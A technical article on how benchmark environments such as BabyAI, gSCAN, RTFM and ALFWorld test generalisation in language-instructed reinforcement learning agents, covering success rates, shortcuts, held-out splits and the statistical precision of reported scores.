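# What benchmark environments can show about generalisation in language-instructed reinforcement learning agents

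## Instructed agents, their test environments and the claims made about them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. While a chess-playing agent has the same goal in every game, a language-instructed agent is given its goal as a sentence, such as "open the door on your left", and a single trained agent should be able to follow many such instructions.

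Most testing of these agents happens in simulation, often in a grid world, which is a board of square cells holding objects, on which the agent moves and acts in discrete steps. Grid worlds take little compute to run, and their makers control every detail. People usually draw conclusions from them about more than grids. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the survival game Crafter and argued that a method that performs well in it has a high chance of coping with other environments. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) presented reading as a promising route to generalisation in new environments. Other conclusions concern robustness (irrelevant changes do not disrupt the agent's behaviour) and interpretability (a person can understand what the agent is doing). Whether a test score supports any of these conclusions depends on how the environment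 works and on what exactly the conclusion means.

### One episode in BabyAI

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced an environment that shows the basic loop in a simple form. Its world is MiniGrid, a grid of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. A small grammar generates the instructions.

Suppose an episode opens with the instruction "put a ball next to the blue door". The agent stands in a room, facing north. It receives only the 7 by 7 block of cells in front of it, as an array with three integers per cell: one for the type of object, one for its colour, and one for whether a door is open, closed or locked. Walls and closed doors block the view. Here the array contains a green ball two cells straight ahead and a blue door in the right-hand wall, one row ahead and three columns over.

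The agent now chooses one of seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. A competent agent moves forward to reach the ball, receives a new array and picks up the ball. It then turns right to face the door, with two empty cells between them. It moves forward once and drops the ball in the remaining cell, next to the door. The verifier, a program that checks the agent's actions against the instruction, registers success, and the episode ends.

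The agent receives a reward only at that point, equal to 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With a limit of 50 steps, the five actions above earn 0.91, a forty-step solution earns 0.28, and failing to finish within the limit earns nothing. Researchers mostly report a coarser figure, the success rate, which is the share of test episodes that the agent completes within the step limit.

If the agent is in the same room but the instruction is "open the blue door", the best first action is still to move forward. The best actions differ only at the second step, so an observer who saw only the first could not tell which instruction the agent had received, or whether the instruction had made any difference. An agent's instruction dependence is the degree to which its actions change when the instruction changes and all else stays fixed.

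### Policies, contexts and the generalisation gap

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Without language, a policy is a function π(a | o), the probability of taking action a given observation o. An instructed agent's policy also takes the instruction u as input, and is written π(a | o, u). Because a 7 by 7 view leaves most of a maze out of sight, agents usually have some memory, and o then stands for the whole history of observations and actions so far. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Imitation learning fits the policy to demonstrations of successful behaviour, which BabyAI generates with a hand-written bot.

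Neither kind of training requires the policy to use the instruction u. If some feature of the scene predicts the rewarded actions as well as u does, a policy that ignores u does as well as one that uses it. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning a cue other than the intended one that is enough to score well. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that in extreme cases an instruction-following agent may function without any proper link between the words and what it observes.

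Claiming that an agent copes with new situations requires defining what a situation is and what makes it new. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) does this by extending the field's standard model, the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The contextual Markov decision process adds a set C of contexts and a probability distribution over them. At the start of each episode, the environment draws one context c, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The context determines the starting state, the transitions, the rewards and what the agent observes, while the set of actions is the same in every context.

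In BabyAI, the context determines the room layout, the objects, the agent's starting position and the instruction, which in turn determines what earns a reward. In other environments, the context also determines the rules, such as which weapon defeats which monster. The agent observes the instruction directly but has to discover much of the rest.

Training then uses one set of contexts, C_train, and testing another, C_test. Write R(π, C) for the expected return of policy π when the environment draws its contexts from the set C. The generalisation gap is

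GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test).

An agent that averages 0.9 on the training contexts and 0.6 on the test contexts has a gap of 0.3. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no further training on the test contexts.

Very different experiments fit this formula. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range of levels that the same generator can produce, so the test includes new levels of a familiar kind. Other experiments use a held-out split, in which the designers exclude certain combinations or values from training and build the test set from those. A robot controller that learns in simulation and then runs on a real robot faces a harder test, since its test contexts come from a source that was not used in training. A report that an agent "generalises" may refer to any of the three.

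The gap can mislead as a measure because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of about zero. The weakest baseline in *RTFM*, a convolutional network, came close to this, winning 24% of training games and 25% of games with unseen rules. The gap can also mislead if the test contexts happen to be easier than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend performance on the test contexts as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. They consider the gap useful when someone needs assurance that an agent will do about as well in deployment as it did in training, and would accept a lower average in return.

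### The standard environments

A handful of environments supply much of the evidence about instructed agents, and they differ in ways that limit what each can show.

In RTFM (short for Read to Fight Monsters), the agent has to defeat a monster from a named team. A document that changes every episode lists each team's monsters and the weapons that work against each kind of monster. To win, the agent has to find the target monster, work out which weapon beats it, fetch that weapon and then attack. In Messenger, by Hanjie and colleagues, the agent has to carry a message to a goal while avoiding an enemy, and a written manual describes which character plays which role. The cells of RTFM's grid contain the same words as the document, whereas Messenger shows its characters as arbitrary symbols, so the agent has to learn from reward alone that "mounted warrior" refers to, for example, symbol number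 2.

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, but gives no instructions. *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) adds instructions to Craftax, a faster environment of the same type. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets six types of household chores, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. It has two matched versions, one in which the agent reads descriptions and issues text commands, and one with rendered images and low-level movements.

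gSCAN is the odd one out, because it is a supervised dataset set in a grid world. As Ruis, Andreas and colleagues designed it in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), a model receives a command and the initial state of the grid once, then writes out the whole sequence of actions, which the test compares with a reference sequence. There is no reward and no second look at the world. It belongs with the others because its splits target systematic generalisation, the handling of new combinations of words and concepts that a learner has met separately.

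| Environment | What the agent receives | Where the language comes from | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (on MiniGrid) | 7 × 7 symbolic view and an instruction | A small grammar | Layout, objects and instruction, drawn afresh from the same generator |
| gSCAN | The whole grid as symbols and a command | A grammar | Combinations absent from training, such as an adverb with a new verb; longer action sequences |
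| RTFM | A grid of words, a goal, a document and an inventory | Human-written templates, filled in by program | Which monsters are on which team and what defeats them |
| Messenger | A 10 × 10 grid of symbols and a manual | 5,316 descriptions by crowdworkers | Which character has which role; the wording of the manual |
| Crafter | A 64 × 64 pixel image of the surroundings and inventory | None | A new world in every episode, with no separate test set |
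| CrafText | An image or a vector of the surroundings and an instruction | GPT-4, working from goal templates | Rewordings of training goals; new combinations of familiar objects |
| ALFWorld | A text description or an image of a room, and a goal | Templates, with human-written goals as an extra test | Placement of objects in known rooms; rooms never seen in training |

The number of instructions in a benchmark can be a misleading measure of the size of its language. BabyAI's grammar yields 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions from some thirty words by combining colours, objects, places and clauses, so an agent may handle billions of them without ever dealing with a synonym. CrafText has only 3,924 instructions, but its vocabulary is about 3,000 words (the paper gives 2,923 in one place and 3,423 in another), and a furnace may also be called a kiln, a smelter or a forge.

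Crafter's success rates measure how often the agent unlocked each achievement during training, within a budget of one million steps. Every episode takes place in a new world, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising routes. But the rates combine how fast the agent learned with how good it became, and there is no C_test to compare with C_train.

The agents have changed more than the environments. Early baselines were fairly small networks trained for one environment, some with a ready-made text encoder. Since about 2023, many of the agents tested have been large language models. *SmartPlay* (2023) had such models play Crafter, and later work fine-tunes them by imitation or reinforcement learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), for example, trained agents on four of ALFWorld's task types and kept two for testing. The interaction loop is the same, with text in place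 of arrays. For example, in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the ALFWorld prompt lists ten skills, such as "open" and "heat", and the model has to answer with one of them.

This shift complicates the formalism. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, fine-tuned two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on five environments, including BabyAI and ALFWorld. Before any fine-tuning, the larger model already averaged 67 points out of 100 on BabyAI. That ability came from its pretraining text, which a grid-world generator does not describe, so C_train is no longer fully known and neither is the novelty of any test context. Scores on BabyAI also may not be comparable between these models and the original agents, because these models work in text, with at most 20 turns per test episode, while the original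 agents read arrays of integers.

### Generality, robustness and interpretability as testable claims

**Generality** is success over a stated range of new contexts, and a claim that omits the range can't be tested. Kirk and colleagues argue that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems, and that getting better at some could mean getting worse at others. They borrow several distinctions from research on language and illustrate them with an agent that stacks blocks. It might build new configurations from blocks it knows (systematicity), build higher stacks than it did in training (productivity), or stack blocks of a new colour just as well (substitutivity). An agent that succeeds at one of these may still fail at another.

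Claims of generality also differ in whether they concern a training method or a trained agent. Hafner argues that a training method that produces good Crafter players should also produce good players of other games, after fresh training on each. A trained Crafter player could not run in BabyAI, because the two environments have different inputs and actions. Papers easily shift from claims about methods to claims about agents. For language models, claims about a trained agent can at least be tested, since one model can read and write text in any of these environments.

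**Robustness** is stable behaviour under changes that do not alter what the agent should do, such as another shade of wall or an extra object in a far corner. A controlled change of this kind is a perturbation. The natural test is to run each episode with and without the perturbation and compare the results, because the average can stay the same even when the agent fails some episodes it used to pass and passes others it used to fail. Generality concerns contexts that may call for new behaviour. By these definitions, the reworded goals in CrafText test robustness, and its new combinations of objects test generality.

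Whoever tests robustness must decide which changes should not affect the agent's behaviour, and the answer depends on the task. In BabyAI, the colour of a key is irrelevant to "go to the ball" if the ball is in the same room, but it matters if a locked door is in the way, because a key only opens doors of its own colour. Stable behaviour alone does not show robustness, since an agent that always turns left behaves the same under any perturbation. A claim of robustness therefore presupposes that the agent can do the task and that its behaviour changes when something relevant changes, starting with the instruction.

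**Interpretability** means that a person can find out from the agent what it is pursuing and predict what it will do. A judge who sees the agent's internal state, or the text it writes while acting, but not the instruction, should be able to name the object the agent is pursuing. If the experimenter then moves that object, or adds a second one that matches half the description, the judge should be able to predict the agent's next moves. A fair test compares the judge's predictions with those of someone who has seen only the room and the instruction, because a competent agent in a simple room goes more or less straight to the named object, and a person can predict that without any insight into the agent.

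Interpretability is often claimed in a weaker sense. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) give it as one reason for using symbols rather than images in *SILG*, a collection of five environments with a common interface, but they are describing the environment, not the agent. One of the CrafText agents receives a step-by-step plan in plain English, which GPT-4 writes from the instruction. A separate network then chooses the actions, and a readable plan does not show whether the network follows it.

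### When a score supports a claim

A score supports the claim that an agent has some property only if an agent without the property would have scored lower. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probability of the score if the agent has the property and its probability if the agent doesn't. If an agent without the property would do just as well, the ratio is 1, and even a perfect score is no evidence either way.

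In BabyAI's easiest level, GoToObj, the instruction tells the agent to go to an object, and the room contains exactly one. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues note that solving it requires no understanding of language. A 100% success rate there is evidence that the agent can navigate, but not that it understands instructions. The GoToLocal level adds distractor objects. With four objects in the room, an agent that ignores the instruction, walks to one at random and stays there would succeed a quarter of the time, so a success rate near 100% rules out that strategy.

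A high success rate in BabyAI does not rule out an agent that ignores the instruction, because the reward rule has no penalty for going to the wrong object first. If the step limit were generous, an agent that visited each object in turn would usually reach the right one in time. Its reward would be lower than that of an agent that went straight there, since reward falls with every step, but a table of success rates would not show the difference. RTFM and Messenger prevent this strategy from working, because attacking the wrong monster or running into an enemy loses the game.

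So the rule always involves a particular rival, a definite agent that lacks the property, and good environments are built with rivals in mind. Hafner objects that the Atari games, long the standard test in the field, are nearly deterministic and let an agent approximately memorise its moves. Generating a new world for every episode rules out that agent, but not one that has learned habits which suit all worlds from the same generator. This is one reason Kirk and colleagues consider purely procedural generation too imprecise a tool. Whenever a gSCAN instruction uses a word like "small", the grid also contains a larger object of the same kind, so a model that ignores the adjective cannot tell which one is meant. Messenger goes further, because two of its games can look identical on the grid and differ only in the manual, so no policy that ignores the manual can win both consistently.

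A success rate on any test set cannot show that an agent is interpretable, because a network that nobody can understand may still complete every episode. Claims of interpretability therefore need a different kind of measurement. Similarly, a score from unperturbed episodes alone cannot show that an agent is robust, because an agent that relies on an incidental cue does well as long as the cue is present.

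A low score is evidence that an agent lacks a property only if an agent with that property would have scored higher. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent on the text version of ALFWorld, where it completed 35% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. In the visual version, with an object detector and a movement controller attached, it completed 10%. With a perfect detector and controller, it completed 26%. Most of the drop therefore came from errors in detection and movement, so the 10% is a poor measure of how well the agent understood its goals.

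## Success rates on tasks drawn as in training

Researchers most often test an instructed agent on new episodes from the generator that produced its training episodes, and report the success rate. BabyAI is useful for working out what this score means because its generator is simple enough to describe in full.

### The language and the levels

BabyAI's grammar builds instructions from descriptions of objects. A description consists of an article ("a" or "the"), one of six colours or none, one of four nouns (ball, box, key, door), and one of four locations, such as "on your left", or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions, of which 70 are of doors. A single command can be to go to anything (280 versions), pick up anything but a door (210), open a door (70), or put anything but a door next to anything (210 × 280 = 58,800), for a total of 59,360. A phrase is one command or two joined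 by "and", so there are S = 59,360 + 59,360² phrases. An instruction is one phrase or two joined by "then" or "after you", so there are S + 2S² instructions, or about 2.48 × 10¹⁹. About 96% of these consist of four "put" commands.

The 19 levels combine parts of this language with other skills, which the BabyAI paper calls competencies. They include ignoring distractor objects, finding a way through a maze of nine rooms, clearing a blocked path, unlocking doors and carrying out commands in order. GoToLocal takes place in one room. Its page in the MiniGrid documentation, Farama Foundation's *Go To Local*, lists only one form of instruction: "go to the", one of six colours, and then "ball", "box" or "key", which gives 18 instructions. BossLevel uses the whole grammar and requires every competency.

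In an early copy of the code, in Facebook's *modeling_long_term_future*, the verifier starts each episode by listing the objects that match the description. After every step, it checks whether the cell in front of the agent holds one of them, and if so, a "go to" command is complete. Locations are relative to the agent's starting position and direction, so an agent told to "go to the ball on your left" has to remember which way it first faced.

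### The baseline scores

In 2018, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained their baseline agent by imitation, on one million demonstrations per level. It reached a 100% success rate on four levels and 77% on BossLevel. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised the BossLevel score to 90.4% with the same number of demonstrations by making three small changes. They removed a pooling step that discarded detail from the image, added connections that let image information bypass some layers, and represented each cell by learned vectors instead of raw integers.

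| Level | Task | Success in 2018 (%) | Success in 2020 (%) | Mean steps in a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | Go to the only object in the room | 100 | 100 | 5.2 |
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball, among distractors | 100 | 100 | 5.4 |
| GoToLocal | Go to the named object, among distractors | 99.8 | 100 | 5.0 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one named object next to another, in one room | 99.2 | 100 | 12.4 |
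| GoTo | Go to a named object, perhaps in another room | 99.4 | 100 | 56.8 |
| GoToSeq | Carry out "go to" commands in order | 95.4 | 96.7 | 72.7 |
| GoToImpUnlock | Go to an object in a locked room, with no mention of the lock | 87.2 | 84.0 | 110 |
| BossLevel | Any instruction in the grammar | 77 | 90.4 | 84.3 |

Almost every test episode is new to the agent. Seven objects, each of 18 possible kinds, can be arranged in a room of 36 cells in about 5 × 10¹⁵ ways, so a test room is very unlikely to match any of a million training rooms. A million demonstrations also cover at most one in 25 trillion of the instructions that BossLevel allows. An agent therefore could not have reached these scores just by memorising rooms and whole instructions.

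A success rate on tasks drawn as in training estimates how often the agent will succeed on further episodes from the same generator. It does not show that the agent can handle anything unlike its training. In GoToLocal, a million demonstrations present each of the 18 instructions about 55,000 times. In BossLevel, many of the longer test sentences are new, but every colour has occurred with every noun in training because the standard test holds nothing out. Other BabyAI experiments do hold out instructions. The success rate is all a user needs to know if the agent will only work in such mazes, but most claims of generality are broader.

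### How much data the agent needs

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues were less interested in the final score than in sample efficiency, which they measured as the number of demonstrations or episodes an agent needs to reach a 99% success rate. On GoToLocal, an agent needed between 149,000 and 193,000 demonstrations, or between 0.9 and 1.1 million episodes of reinforcement learning. An agent would be expected to need more episodes than demonstrations, because an episode provides only a single reward at the end, while a demonstration provides the right action at every step.

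They made this choice because they hoped people would eventually teach such agents, and a person can provide only so many examples. Giving 149,000 demonstrations for a level with 18 instructions would take a person over 400 hours at ten seconds each. Measuring data requirements also helps distinguish agents whose final scores are now too similar to tell them apart. The 2020 agent, for example, scored 100% on 14 of the 19 levels.

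Sample efficiency depends at least as much on how an agent processes what it sees as on how well it learns language. An agent that treats "red" as the same word in every instruction should need fewer examples than one that learns each instruction separately. But Hui and colleagues did not change the part of the network that encodes the instruction, and their agent still needed far fewer demonstrations to pass 99% on GoToLocal. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

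| Level and agent | 5,000 demonstrations | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 2018 design | 72.5% | 79.9% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 99.6% |
| GoToLocal, 2020 design | 84.2% | 94.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| PutNextLocal, 2018 design | 22.3% | 39.1% | 80.8% | 93.9% | 99.3% |
| PutNextLocal, 2020 design | 12.5% | 24.9% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 100% |

On PutNextLocal, the older design succeeds more often than the newer one with 10,000 demonstrations, but less often with 100,000. Which design learns faster therefore depends on the target success rate, and the 99% target is a convention.

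The figures for reinforcement learning are also unstable. When Hui and colleagues reran the 2018 design on GoToLocal, it needed 1.3 million episodes on average, more than the original estimate. The 2020 design needed 611,000, with a standard deviation of 760,000 across ten runs. For an intermediate version of the network, halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) raised the requirement on another level, PickupLoc, from 710,000 to 1.7 million episodes. A sample-efficiency figure reflects the whole training setup, and attributing a difference to any one part of it takes considerable care.

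### Succeeding without reading

Three of the four levels on which the 2018 agent scored 100% require no reading. In GoToObj, the lone object determines the task, so the scene entropy (the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known) is zero. GoToRedBall and an easier variant give the same instruction in every episode, so an agent can learn a constant goal without reading the text. The developers drew this distinction in the documentation of Mila's *Baby AI Game*, an early prototype from the Montreal institute where BabyAI began. They label "open the red door" as a test of image understanding, and levels with a choice of doors as tests of image and text understanding.

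When a task offers a choice of objects, how much the score shows depends on whether a mistake ends the episode. According to Farama Foundation, an episode of GoToLocal ends when the agent goes to the object or runs out of time, but not when it goes to a wrong object. The early code in Facebook's repository works the same way, since its verifier can only classify a command as complete or not yet complete. An agent that visits every object in turn can therefore fail only by running out of time.

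Demonstrations in GoToLocal take about five steps. If each leg of a tour takes as long, an agent that tours the seven objects needs roughly 35 steps at most and reaches the right one after about 20 on average. With a limit of 64 steps, it would succeed in nearly every episode, just like an agent that goes straight to the right object. Only their rewards would differ, because the reward falls with every step. The tour would earn 0.72 on average and the direct route 0.93.

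A stricter rule for ending episodes can greatly lower an agent's success rate. Mila's prototype had a level with four different doors, in which the normal episode ended once the agent had carried out the instruction. In a "debug" version, the episode ended when the agent opened any door. An agent that opens the doors one after another, in an order unrelated to the instruction, would succeed almost always under the normal rule and a quarter of the time under the debug rule. Another remedy is to make the agent signal that it has finished. In Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, a separate MiniGrid task, the agent earns its reward by choosing the action "done" next to the correct object. This stops an agent from succeeding by accident as it walks past, but an agent could still succeed by choosing "done" at each object in turn unless a wrong "done" were penalised.

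The published baselines probably do not visit the objects in the room one by one until they reach the right one. The imitation-trained agent learned from a bot that heads for its goal, and reinforcement learning favours short routes because they earn more reward. It is more plausible that an agent uses only part of the instruction. If it used the colour and ignored the noun, it might try the red key before the red ball and still succeed after a few extra steps. Comparing the agent's average episode length with the bot's would help to detect this, but in its results for all 19 levels, *BabyAI 1.1* gives episode lengths only for the demonstrations.

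The "put" levels are better evidence that an agent uses the instruction. Seven objects form 42 ordered pairs, and trying them all at about 12 steps per pair would take roughly 500 steps. The same lenient rule for ending an episode therefore matters much less on these levels. Unless the step limit is very generous, an agent cannot get near 100% on PutNextLocal by trial and error, so the 99.2% success rate reported in 2018 already shows that the agent was using the instruction.

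### The precision of a single score

Each baseline score comes from 512 test episodes. If the agent's true success rate is p and the test has n independent episodes, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 77% on 512 episodes, this is 1.86 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin of error is about ±3.6 points for 77% and ±2.6 points for 90.4%. The 13.4-point gain on BossLevel is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of episodes.

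Smaller differences need more caution. Hui and colleagues write that their changes improved performance on all levels, but on GoToImpUnlock the score fell from 87.2% to 84.0%. The margin of error on that difference is ±4.3 points, so the new agent may be slightly worse or no worse. Distinguishing two agents whose success rates differ by a point or two takes far more than 512 episodes.

The simple formula breaks down near 100% because it gives a perfect score an error of zero. The Wilson interval, which contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is more suitable. For 507 successes in 512 episodes, or 99.0%, it runs from about 97.7% to 99.6%. Even 512 successes in 512 episodes are compatible with a true rate of 99.3%. This matters because BabyAI's developers count a level as solved at 99%. In the 2018 results, Pickup passes with 99% and PutNext misses with 98.8%, a difference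 of one episode in 512.

These margins do not include variation between training runs. The network starts from random values, and a different start can produce a better or worse agent. Because training took a lot of computation, Hui and colleagues trained only one network per level for their full set of results. Their smaller experiments suggest that this could matter for BossLevel. On PutNextLocal with 50,000 demonstrations, ten networks of the 2020 design averaged 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The variation nearly disappeared once the average approached 100%, but the success rate on BossLevel is not yet that high.

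### Language models on the same environment

Recent BabyAI scores come from pretrained language models that receive a description of the room as text. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned two such models by reinforcement learning on 810 BabyAI tasks and tested them on 90 others. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 61.8 to 86.6 points out of 100, and the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67.0 to 88.8. The larger model reached 90.7 after further training on a simulated shopping website. The 2018 agent, which had no pretraining, needed about a million episodes to master the GoToLocal level alone.

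They also have an easier task in one respect, because the environment lists the available actions at each turn, including entries such as "go to red ball 1". With one choice, they can make a walk that the older agents had to work out step by step. They could also tour the room at one turn per object, with 20 turns allowed. Some evidence suggests they don't, since the smaller model's average episode fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 after training on the easier half of the tasks.

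The scores have wide margins of error. Xi and colleagues ran every test task eight times and averaged the results. If the 720 attempts were independent, a score of 88.8 would have a margin of at most ±2.3 points. But attempts at the same task are probably similar, and if all eight attempts at each task had the same result, the margin could be as large as ±6.5. The larger model's reported scores of 95.6 on easier tasks and 74.5 on harder ones average to 86.7 over the 90 tasks, not 88.8, so one of the three figures is probably a misprint.

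The 88.8 and the 90.4% on BossLevel are not on the same scale. The 90.4% is a success rate on the hardest level, for an agent that chooses every turn and step itself. Xi and colleagues describe BabyAI's reward as dense, meaning that it can take values between 0 and 1, so their 88.8 may not be the share of tasks completed.

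## New combinations of familiar words

BabyAI's standard levels pair every colour with every noun in training, so they cannot show how an agent would handle a pairing it was not trained on. A held-out split tests this by reserving some combinations for testing. For example, to find out whether a model can combine "pull" with "while spinning", a designer removes every training example that contains both, keeps many examples of pulling in other manners and of spinning during other actions, and then tests the model only on pulling while spinning. A control test on ordinary examples shows whether the model has learned the task at all. If the model passes the control test but fails the held-out split, the new combination is the likely reason.

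### From SCAN to gSCAN

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni popularised this kind of test in 2018 with SCAN, a dataset of simple navigation commands. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command is paired with a sequence of actions. "Run twice", for example, maps to RUN RUN. SCAN has no environment for the commands to refer to, so a model only has to translate one string of symbols into another.

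SCAN's best-known split concerns the word "jump". *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a training set that contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" by itself, and a test set that contains all other commands with "jump". A model that has learned what "twice" does to "walk" and "run" should be able to follow "jump twice". A later split withholds "around right" but keeps "around left" and other uses of "right". According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), the original models did very well on a random split but struggled with new combinations.

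The random split is much easier than it looks. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), citing Lake and Baroni, notes that even with 98% of the training data removed, every test command without a conjunction still appeared in training, about eight times on average.

Within two years, several new methods could handle at least some of SCAN's held-out splits. Ruis and colleagues argued that these methods largely exploited artefacts of SCAN. Each SCAN verb stands for one action symbol, so swapping one word in the command and the matching symbol in the output turns "walk twice" into "jump twice". One method used a network built to treat the verbs as interchangeable. Another, GECA, generated extra training examples by swapping fragments that occur in similar contexts. Neither has to handle a word whose effect depends on the situation.

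Ruis and colleagues built gSCAN to remove this shortcut. It places commands in a grid world, where changing one word can change the target object, the route to it and the manner of moving. Their results support the criticism of GECA, which clearly improved on their baseline on only one held-out split and lowered the score on ordinary examples from 98% to 88%. They did not run the other methods, which they judged inapplicable to gSCAN without major changes. The need for such changes shows that those methods were narrow, but it is weaker evidence that their success on SCAN was spurious.

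SCAN is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, uses it to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that many Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have achieved good to perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests. But according to *ALTA* (2024), none had reliably solved the hardest splits without a symbolic program that broke down the task or generated training data. Those splits require longer outputs or make the combinations in training and test as different as possible.

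### The splits from A to H

gSCAN's splits A to H use a 6 by 6 grid, and an answer counts as correct only if every action matches. One training set of 367,933 examples serves all eight splits in the table. The last column gives the mean score of the baseline network that Ruis and colleagues trained three times.

| Split | Missing from training | Example of a test | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
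| A: random | Nothing systematic | "Walk to the small red circle", with the circle in a new place | 97.7 |
| B: yellow squares | Commands that call a yellow square "yellow" | "Walk to the yellow square" | 55.0 |
| C: red squares | Red squares as targets | "Walk to the red square" | 23.5 |
| D: new direction | Targets south-west of the agent | "Walk to the blue square", which lies to the south-west | 0.0 |
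| E: relative size | Circles of size 2 described as "small" | "Walk to the small circle", among larger circles | 35.0 |
| F: hidden weight | Pushing squares of size 3 | "Push the square", which takes two pushes per cell | 92.5 |
| G: new adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | "Walk to the circle cautiously" | 0.0 |
| H: adverb with new verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | "Pull the circle while spinning" | 22.7 |

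The training set contains the parts that most of these tests combine. Yellow squares are the target 16,725 times, under names such as "the square" or "the big square", while red squares appear only as background objects. Circles of size 2 are the target 29,966 times, but are never called "the small circle". For split F, the model has to infer that a square of size 3 is heavy from 7,656 examples of pulling one. The adverbs add actions at every step. "Cautiously" means turning left, right, right and left before moving, and "while spinning" means making four left turns. Training includes 66,229 examples of "while spinning" and 68,700 of "pull", but no examples that combine the two.

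Some of the baseline's scores look better than they are. On split E, it scored 53% when the command also named a colour, about what a model that ignores "small" would get by picking at random between the two circles of that colour. The 55% on split B has a standard deviation of 39 points across the three training runs, so the same network could fail after one run and nearly pass after another.

A held-out split is a fair test only if the training data determine the right answer. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal showed in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022) that one split of *ReaSCAN* (2021), a successor to gSCAN with more complex commands, fails this condition. The training commands join two conditions with "and", as in "the square that is in the same row as the cylinder and in the same column as the circle". The test commands replace "and" with "that is", so the last condition applies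 to the cylinder instead of the square. Nothing in training distinguishes the two connectors in that position, so a low score on this split is weak evidence about a model's ability to generalise.

A similar objection applies to split G, because a single demonstration of "cautiously" fits many possible rules. However, even with 50 demonstrations, the baseline got just 4.6% right.

### A general-purpose model passes four held-out splits

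Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, trained a Transformer that was not designed for gSCAN, and it outperformed the specialised models on most splits. The network has one stream for the command and one for the grid. Cross-modal attention lets each stream use information from the other, so the representation of the word "red" can depend on what is in the grid, and the representation of a cell can depend on the command.

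Averaged over five training runs, the model scored 99.95% on the random split, 99.90% on B, 99.25% on C, 99.02% on E and 99.98% on F. It scored 0% on D and G, and 22% on H.

Testing only on the random split (A) would have understated the value of cross-modal attention. The model without cross-modal attention scored 96.7% on A, about three points lower than the model with it. On yellow squares (B), it scored 31%, which was 68 points lower. It also fell to 32% on C and 43% on E, but still scored 96.5% on F.

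To find out why the model failed on D, G and H, Qiu and colleagues checked where the agent stopped. It stopped at the right place in 97.9% of cases on G and 88.2% on H. So it had usually found the right object but failed to act in the required manner. In one example from H, the agent reached the object it should pull but left out some of the required actions.

On D, the agent never reached the target, though it ended in the correct row 45% of the time and the correct column 33% of the time. In one case, the agent faced east and the target was to the south-west. The correct route was to turn left twice, walk west, turn left again and walk south. The model output "turn right, walk", which takes the agent south but not west. Ruis and colleagues had found the same pattern in their baseline, which attended to the correct cell but output the wrong route.

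*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) distinguishes between tests that require a familiar kind of output for a new combination of inputs (B, C, E and F) and tests that require a new combination of outputs (D, G and H). The Transformer handled the tests with familiar outputs and failed the others.

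The failures on gSCAN are hard to apply to reinforcement learning agents, partly because the gSCAN model plans its actions without observing the grid after each step. An agent that did observe it could walk west until the target was due south, a situation it had encountered in training. A score of 0% on split D therefore does not show that such an agent would fail.

The other is the scoring of long sequences. An exact-match score does not distinguish an agent that misses one turn from an agent that never spins. Correct answers on H average 43 actions, compared with 14 in training. A model that got each action right 96.5% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect 43-action sequence in 22% of cases. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model got nearly all of the random split right, and that split includes sequences of up to 69 actions.

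### When the ranking of models depends on the split

The remaining errors had little to do with finding objects, so Qiu and colleagues made the objects harder to find. They generated about 260,000 examples with commands such as "walk to the blue square north of the red circle" and added distractors so that the model had to use the spatial relation. Sikarwar and colleagues later tested their own Transformer, GroCoT, on the same splits.

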